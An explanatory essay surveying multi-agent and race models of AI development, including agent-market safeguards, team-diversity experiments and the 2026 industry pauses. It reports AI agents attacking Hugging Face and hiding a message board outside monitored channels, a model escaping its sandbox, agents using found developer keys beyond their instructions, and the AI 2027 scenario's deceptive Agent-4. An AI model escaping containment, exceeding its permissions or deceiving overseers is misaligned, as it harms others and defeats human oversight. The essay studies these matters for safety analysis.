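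The economic argument is that a leading model can do almost any job, but most jobs don't need it. In a made-up example, a firm sorts a million customer emails a month. A leading model costs 2 cents per email, or $20,000 a month, and a small specialised one costs a tenth of a cent, or $1,000. If the leading model makes 10,000 fewer mistakes, it is worth the extra $19,000 only if a mistake costs the firm more than $1.90. Many firms will choose the cheap model, so developers will supply thousands of specialised models, along with software that sends each job to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents.

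How soon this happens depends partly on how much work it takes to connect agents. Common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, let agents find and use each other's tools without custom programming. If connecting agents continues to take a lot of work, the network will stay sparse. Tomašev and colleagues also think the change could be sudden, for instance if somebody introduces a much better program for assigning tasks.

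In one example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that no member could produce alone. Agent A takes the assignment and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results.

This example soon became outdated. When the paper came out, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Within months, METR was reporting agents that completed projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. One general agent with a search engine and somewhere to run code can now do all four jobs. A firm might still give the filings to a cheaper model, so cost remains a reason to divide the work. But then the patchwork only makes general ability cheaper, while the hypothesis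 was about where that ability would first come from.

Testing a single system would not reveal a patchwork AGI, so Tomašev and colleagues propose asking whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Since the change may be gradual, they suggest watching trends as well as thresholds.

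A hundred agents can outperform one agent working alone even if they never exchange a message, because they make a hundred attempts and some will succeed where a single attempt fails. A fair test would have to give the single agent as much computing power as the network used.

### Rules for a market of agents

If general ability belongs to a network, making each agent safe may not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards.

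| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents deal with each other | An agent deposits a bond and loses it if an overseer finds malice or negligence |
| Baseline agent safety | Set conditions for entering the market | Authorised people can reliably stop the agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch problems as they happen | Software searches for clusters that may be turning into an "intelligence core" |
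| Regulation | Supply outside authority | Insurers charge more to cover riskier agents |

The market would operate in a sandbox, with controls wherever information or money passes in or out. Each agent would have an unforgeable ID tied to a legal owner. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt activity if transactions surged.

Some of the rules use prices. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, every other agent's searches get slower and less accurate. Under the proposal, an agent would pay a high fee to add material 95% identical to what is already there, and little to add something new and verifiable.

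Prices can also work against safety, because careful agents cost more and take longer, so customers may prefer careless ones. The paper suggests safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. This should work when the customer would be harmed by an accident, but a customer has little reason to pay extra if the harm falls on somebody else.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market in the sandbox is useful only because agents' work reaches the real world, and that every route out can also carry harm. They want people to approve consequential actions but doubt that people could keep up. If agents proposed 100,000 such actions a day and each took two minutes to check, checking them would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

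Several layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Agents, AI overseers and monitoring software that all run on the same model could easily miss the same attacks.

The paper also argues that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions more easily than thoughts. This applies only to transactions that pass through the market, and agents can communicate elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, built their message board inside a software store that nobody had intended for conversation.

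### The case for diverse teams

One reason to use many agents is to save money. Another is that a varied team might solve problems that even the best single agent cannot. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that breakthroughs will come from teams of AI agents that think in different ways, and that developers focus too much on building and ranking single models.

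They expect such teams to have a broader range of ideas, to include both cautious and adventurous members, and to keep pursuing unpopular ideas for longer. One researcher would find it hard to be both cautious and adventurous. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on bacteria anyway, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published evidence for a bacterial cause. A more uniform profession might have dropped the idea.

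Evans and colleagues see intelligence as social. They say that among primates it grew with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. They also point out that social scientists have studied team size, hierarchy and division of labour for a century, and that AI developers have used almost none of this research.

### The Hong and Page theorem

Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004. It concerns a finite list of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from one solution, looks for improvements and stops when it can't find any more. A team passes its best solution around until no member can improve it. The theorem has these conditions:

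- A solver never ends up with a worse solution than it started with.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can improve it.
- One type of solver has a higher average result than all the others.

Suppose you draw a pool of problem solvers at random from a limited number of types, with repeats allowed. If the pool and the team are both large enough, a team picked at random from the pool will beat an equally large team of the pool's best individual performers.

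A small example shows why. There are four designs, worth 60, 70, 80 and 100, and two types of solver, P and Q.

| Starting design | P stops at | Q stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 92.5 | 80 |

P is the better solver, so the ten best performers in a large pool are ten copies of P. They all get stuck at 70, so the team averages 92.5, the same as one P. A random team of ten will almost certainly include both types. When a mixed team starts at 70, Q moves to 80 and P then moves to 100, so the team always finds the best design.

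The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has very little content. Its team of "the best" has identical members, and the random team wins because the conditions already guarantee that somebody can improve any solution short of the best. Thompson also noted that the original statement needed another condition, that no two solutions have the same value. She further argued that randomness, not diversity, explained the results of Hong and Page's computer simulations, but Singer disputed this in a 2019 paper.

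Thompson is right that the theorem can't show that a real committee should prefer varied members to able ones. The theorem compares a varied group with copies of its ablest member, and real committees aren't made up of copies. But AI companies run thousands of instances of their best model, so the comparison is more realistic for AI than for people.

The theorem's conditions may not hold in practice, since a real collection of models may all get stuck in the same place. The theorem also assumes that teamwork takes no effort and that every member recognises a better solution immediately. It doesn't establish how much better the mixed team performs. If P got stuck from only one starting point in 10,000, adding Q would hardly help, and even a little communication overhead could outweigh the benefit.

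### Teams and single agents on equal terms

Many experiments have compared teams of language models with single models, but a lot of them gave the team more computing power. Five agents that debate for three rounds produce about fifteen answers, so a single agent that answers once is a weak baseline.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, extra attempts improved accuracy, but discussion then undid some of the gain. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote among five debaters' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, and their debate was right 71.5% of the time.

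The other studies mostly had similar results. In 474 comparisons with a single model that also got several attempts or a matched budget, the teams did no better 74% of the time and were 4.2 percentage points behind on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the nine studies are not a random sample, and six of them were designed as sceptical audits. The 74% is therefore not an estimate of how often teams fail to beat a single model in general.

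Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent had the same total budget of thinking tokens as each team (tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write). The teams included a planner with a chain of workers, a pair of debaters, and a group with roles such as fact-finder and sceptic. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and the debaters 37%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the debaters 38%. From that budget upwards, the single agent was generally the best or statistically tied with the best.

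Teams did better in some cases. On one set of questions, with a budget of 500 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent scored 60% and two of the teams scored 66%. Tran and Kiela suspect that the budgets weren't really equal for Gemini models, because a single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its limit and a team's several calls together produced more.

They explain the general result with a rule from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has read and thought, and M the messages that teammates write from C. Then

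I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. But the rule assumes that the agent makes full use of C. Models often overlook things in long or cluttered material, and a team that filters it may then do better. Tran and Kiela also cite another research group's finding that the benefits of teamwork shrink, and can even reverse, as the underlying model improves.

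In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five instances of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse by debating than a single instance given all their information, even though discussion should help most when each member knows something the others don't. All five saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six facts that favoured the right one. The single instance, with all ten facts, chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five debaters chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the four candidates. They brought up all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

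The agents also deferred to one another. An agent that had picked the wrong candidate, and saw its four peers pick the same one, changed its mind 4.4% of the time. When the experimenter replaced the peers' messages with messages about other questions, it changed its mind 63% of the time. Singer and Garzino Demo worry about this kind of early agreement, and in this case discussion made it worse.

These models were small by the standards of late 2026, and OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries much more freely in July. Singer and Garzino Demo also say that current multi-agent systems aren't yet the diverse teams they have in mind. The experiments therefore don't settle their main claim, but they are evidence against the simpler view that letting agents talk to each other makes them smarter.

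Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three situations in which communication between agents can raise accuracy: when they hold different information, when they have an outside check for separating good changes from bad ones, and when they run on different models that make different mistakes.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 a team of OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which had been open for about 90 years. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

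According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company ran all the agents on one unreleased model and divided them into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents from other problems and gave them the new result to build on.

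The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI encouraged groups to try different approaches, used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each, and passed them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, the company switched the agents to it. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form a computer could check.

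The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

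This was an extraordinary success for a team, and it was organised much as Singer and Garzino Demo recommend, with separate clusters that pursued rival ideas before sharing them. The clusters held different information, and the agents could test ideas by running code. These are two of the three situations in which communication can help.

But there was no comparison group, such as 10,000 agents working on the same problem without communicating, or one agent thinking for 130 billion tokens. The model was also new and, by OpenAI's account, much better than its predecessor, so agents running an older model might have found nothing even if they were organised the same way. Some division of labour was probably necessary to finish in four days, because one agent can write only so fast. It is harder to say whether the messages between agents improved the ideas or only saved time.

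People also did some of the organising by choosing the problems, deciding when to concentrate on one and arranging the exchange of ideas. They began after hearing a rumour that two famous problems had been solved, which gave them reason to think the effort might succeed. The rumour came from work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of commercial AI tools. Credit remains in dispute.

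### Do instances of one model count as diverse?

In the Hong and Page theorem, copies of one solver add nothing, because they all get stuck in the same place. But two instances of a language model with the same instructions may try different things, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

How much running many instances of a model helps depends on whether anybody can recognise a correct answer. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the key idea for a proof. One instance will almost certainly fail, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent instances succeeds. Since a computer can check the proof, one success is enough. If the answer were chosen by majority vote, a common mistake would get far more votes than the correct idea. Running more instances doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding the idea.

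Instructions can add more variety. OpenAI could tell one group of instances to prove a statement and another to disprove it, and both would try hard. A human research field can't assign convictions to its members so easily. But different instructions don't change the model's knowledge or habits. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of instances working on different exercises all made the same false assumption that a certain check existed.

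Running different models should help with such shared errors. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, right and wrong answers coincided less often than with Llama alone, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points. A second model improves voting accuracy only if it is right often enough on the questions the first gets wrong to change the outcome. Overlapping training data and distillation may leave rival companies' models with many of the same errors. A company considering a second model could first test it on problems that its current model has failed in all of a thousand attempts.

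## Models with many firms, states and institutions

A company deciding how long to test a new AI system also has to consider when its rivals will release theirs. Models of AI development that include this pressure replace the single agent with several firms or governments, each acting on what it expects the others to do. These models can be a few lines of algebra, stories or tabletop games.

### A race between teams

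*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

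A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point on a scale of ten, so the most skilled team will usually win anyway. If µ is 0.1, risk-taking matters far more than skill.

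Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

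s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first advanced AI, where each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and s is the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. When teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', each chooses s = µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, µ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, and e is the enmity between teams. If µ/(ne) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, and µ and e both equal to 1, s is ½ and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, s falls to ⅕ and the risk rises to 80%.

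The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when every team's capability is public. The leader then knows how close the second team is, and that the second team could win by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile, which happens at s = Δ/e, where s is the leader's safety level, Δ is the size of its lead and e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, because the second team could then catch up only by dropping all its precautions and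 making a disaster certain. If the top two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

Reducing enmity greatly reduces the risk. When µ is 1 and the teams have no information, lowering e from 1 to ½ cuts the risk from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five.

Extra teams usually increase the risk, because a team with less chance of winning has less to lose by being careless. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams are careless, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that all of them are weak. With µ at 5 and e at ½, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

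In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence, however, an extra rival makes it less likely that one AI defeats all the others. So a new developer could lower the chance of a single ruler while raising the chance that the first powerful AI is unsafe.

The model assumes that the race happens once, that the teams can't negotiate, and that caution always slows a team down. The last assumption is often false in practice. For example, poor containment at OpenAI led to an attack on another company and then to a halt in training. The model also treats each team as a single agent with one utility function, so it doesn't represent what happens inside a team.

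### When rivals can slow down together

Real companies race for years and can watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment in the model, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible). Safety knowledge also advances over time. Once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

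In one equilibrium, two equally advanced firms both pause if they are only a little above the safe level, and both race if they are far above it. The further a firm is past the safe level, the less risk each additional step adds, so the firm has less reason to stop. If that is right, it is easier to agree on a pause early than late. Faster safety research doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

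*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competition makes firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. This could be rational if, for example, deploying has a 30% chance of causing ruin, in which case every firm loses 100, and otherwise gains 20 for the firm that deployed. The expected value of deploying is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, so a firm would be better off if nobody deployed. But if its rival is about to deploy anyway, waiting is worse, at −30, because the firm faces the same risk of ruin with no chance of the gain.

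Two 2026 papers model players that are less evenly matched or less idealised. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a leading state and a lagging one each choose between racing and a moratorium. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W, like enmity, measures how bad it is to come second. The paper sets a racing state's safety at 0.85.

Suppose, to keep the sums short, that this means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both states with nothing, and that a state which races against a paused rival is sure to win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85. If the states are equally strong and both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2, which is better than 0.85 as long as W is below 0.3. But a laggard with only a 10% chance of winning can expect 1 − 0.9W from pausing, so it will stay in the moratorium only if W is below about 0.17. Self-interest can therefore support a moratorium,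 but only if losing is tolerable, and it has to be most tolerable for the state that is likely to lose. (A real laggard could not be sure of winning by racing, which would make it easier to keep in.)

Governments currently talk as if losing an AI race would be intolerable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who consider falling behind unacceptable might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

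The other paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), compares how people and language models play a race between two companies that lasts nine rounds on average. In every round, an unsafe choice earns a company 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever its rival does, but adds to a risk the company faces later. The language models tended towards extreme policies, while people's choices varied more. This would matter if governments or companies took strategic advice from AI, because those that consulted similar models might all decide to race or all stop.

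These papers also address whether it is good for rivals to know about each other. Ignorance is safest in the 2013 model, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises recent work, notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because the players can use what they learn in different ways. In a single race without agreements, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. In a long race, it can also check whether the rival has slowed down. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development and makes its last stage less stable. That seems plausible, since an inspector who reports that a rival is a month from finishing also reveals how little time is left to finish first.

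### The whole economy as one decision-maker

Economic models of automation deal with the pace of change more than with who wins. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects three parts. In the first, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which produce more capable AI. In the second, more capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. In the third, automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research. The model includes adjustment costs, because building twice as many chip factories in a year costs more than twice as much.

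Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a similar model of takeoff in 2023. Its central quantity is effective compute, or physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a developer doubles its number of chips and makes its software three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

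How long the last stretch of AI development takes depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the stretch requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the stretch takes four years. But AI that can do a third of the research will speed up the growth, and AI that can do two-thirds will speed it up more. If growth averages a hundredfold a year, the stretch takes two years.

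Tasks that AI can't do yet limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, and AI reduces nine of those hours to almost nothing. The research now goes about ten times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make it go more than ten times as fast until somebody automates the remaining hour of work.

Neither GATE nor Davidson's model includes rival developers, though both look distributed because they spread ability over many tasks, firms and workers. GATE calculates the path of investment that would be best for the economy as a whole, as if one planner had chosen it. Davidson's model has one worldwide stock of chips and one state of the art in software, so it treats the whole industry as a single laboratory.

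This simplification is sensible for estimating how quickly AI could change the economy, but poor for judging how much companies will spend. A company may overspend to beat a rival to a market, or underspend because rivals will copy its discoveries. A planner who cared about everybody would also consider all the harm from a disaster, while the firms in the race models consider only their own share of it, which is a large part of why they race.

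### *AI 2027* and its many actors

The main story of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has no equations but far more actors. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, with other American companies some months behind. A Chinese company, DeepCent, catches up partly because Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. The American president wants to stay ahead of China, and officials gradually become involved in OpenBrain's decisions.

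In AI 2027, the AIs become actors themselves. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain is running about 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking around 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build a successor that will serve its own goals. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using it, and AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, they isolate the copies from each other, find out that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, and replace it with a model whose reasoning they can read.

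The scenario's plot therefore depends on both kinds of model. A single-agent model describes Agent-4's goals and why it hides them. People hesitate to switch it off because OpenBrain's leaders and the government both believe that China is two months behind, and describing that requires a distributed model.

The weakest assumption in *AI 2027*, in light of events in 2026, is probably that 300,000 copies of Agent-4 will act as a collective with one long-term aim. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were much less united. More capable copies may coordinate better, though the scenario assumes this more than it argues for it.

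Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the people behind the scenario now propose delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### What happens when people play it out

The AI Futures Project tested its ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies, governments and sometimes AIs. In Intelligence Rising, a role-play game that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge helped to create, teams play states and technology companies. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, then deal with the consequences of other teams' choices. Players can do things that aren't written into a model's equations, such as breaking a promise or leaking a secret.

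In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported on 43 of these games, played over four years. Races between teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these tended not to be robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because stolen technology could erase a lead. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

We can't estimate probabilities from these 43 games, because the designers decided how dangerous the technology was and how fast it advanced, and the report relies on the facilitators' experience of what kept happening. The players also don't risk losing a real company or election. But the games are good at revealing moves that a formal model has left out. For example, people in a position similar to that of the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model start negotiating a treaty without being told to, an option the model doesn't include.

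Part of what the games describe happened in 2026. A security crisis at OpenAI changed the politics of AI within weeks. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* that President Trump and President Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. It is too early to know how robust the agreement is.

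### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave institutions a much larger role in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when organisations change how they work to use those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the building, the flow of work and the jobs around many small motors.

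On this view, before a hospital lets an AI prescribe drugs, even one that has passed a medical exam, it has to connect the AI to patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes, train staff and satisfy regulators. The AI would also have to prove itself in small matters before anyone trusted it with large ones. This undermines a step in the single-agent argument, because thousands of cautious institutions would have to hand over power to the AI, and most of them would do so slowly.

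The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its deepest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out of it with abilities that their calculations rule out.

Progress since then, from the Navier–Stokes proof to the acceleration at Anthropic, has favoured the reply on the speed of invention without contradicting the claim about hospitals. But the self-improvement loop requires fast adoption only at AI companies, which build their own tools, have few outside rules about how to use them in research, and employ people who are keen to try them. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are real, but they are weakest at these companies.

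Slow adoption also protects people less when the danger comes from misuse or from an AI that ignores the rules. For example, a thief can use AI to break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital has not approved any use of AI.

### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading developers voluntarily held back their own work in the second half of 2026, which gives these models something to explain.

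OpenAI did so first. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as a second reason early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September the company stopped training its latest models again. Hours earlier, Condon reports, it had disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Some had used developer keys they found to get data from the Department of Education, though all of it was public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, this pause ended on 1 October.

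A single-agent model can represent most of this: a system behaves in a way its developer didn't want, and the developer stops it. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A single-agent model can't represent how the value of a pause rises when other companies join it.

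Armstrong and colleagues' model has the opposite problem. If OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, know it, and hate to lose, each should take hardly any precautions. Instead, both slowed down without a guarantee that the other would. Perhaps their enmity is lower than their public rivalry suggests, or a short pause barely affects a firm's position in the race. Lawmakers, customers and OpenAI's own employees, some of whom had resigned, could also punish carelessness. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, because it was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

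Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that caution could spread through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of the race model, skill and safety would no longer conflict, because precautions would attract the people who make a team capable. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also pushes against caution, and the evidence so far is largely his own account of his own company.

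The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

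The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic may well have a product to sell six weeks later than planned, but the estimated delay to capabilities is shorter because its researchers kept working in the meantime and can use whatever they discover when the training run starts.

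A rough calculation for the whole industry gives a similarly small result. If five equally productive companies shared all their discoveries and one stopped all work for six weeks, the field would lose a fifth of six weeks' work, or about eight days.

Lifland expects more from another measure in Amodei's essay, which is to wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

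| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff. The longer wait would also have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. A waiting period works better than a single delay because it interrupts the feedback loop in every cycle. Models in Davidson's tradition can represent this well, even with only one laboratory.

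Single-agent models can't represent China, the subject on which Amodei and Lifland disagree most. Amodei rejects a full halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it, as slowly as is safe, only if negotiations failed. A pause could persuade China to negotiate or let it catch up, depending on what the Chinese government believes and how much it minds coming second.

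### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can't easily prove that it has slowed down, and it can't prove that it is being careful without revealing secrets. Companies tried to solve this problem in autumn 2026 by giving outsiders access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access much like an employee's. It explains that publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators can see the information and publish their conclusions instead. Evaluators need expertise, and to be independent they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

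Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

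In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week visit to review only the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than he had promised.

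This is a fair test of the Race to the Top, and the result is mixed. OpenAI voluntarily copied a practice that Anthropic had adopted, but in a weaker form. The White House accord probably helped, but it also gave OpenAI a lower standard to meet, since OpenAI's announcement refers to the accord and doesn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

The arrangement also suggests a way around the information problem in race models. In the 2013 model, knowing rivals' *capabilities* makes a race more dangerous. Information about their precautions could reassure everyone instead. An embedded evaluator can in principle publish what it learns about precautions and withhold what it learns about capabilities. METR came close to this in its report on Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence but not the main conclusions. The two kinds of information aren't fully separate, though, because a competitor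 who reads that Anthropic is speeding up may decide to hurry.

No single-agent model can account for these redactions, because they make sense only if there are at least three parties: a company with information it wants to keep secret, an outsider it is willing to tell, and a rival that will read whatever the outsider writes.

### The NSA and the code-breaking research

In early December, a government tried to influence the pace of research directly, although the participants disagree about what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

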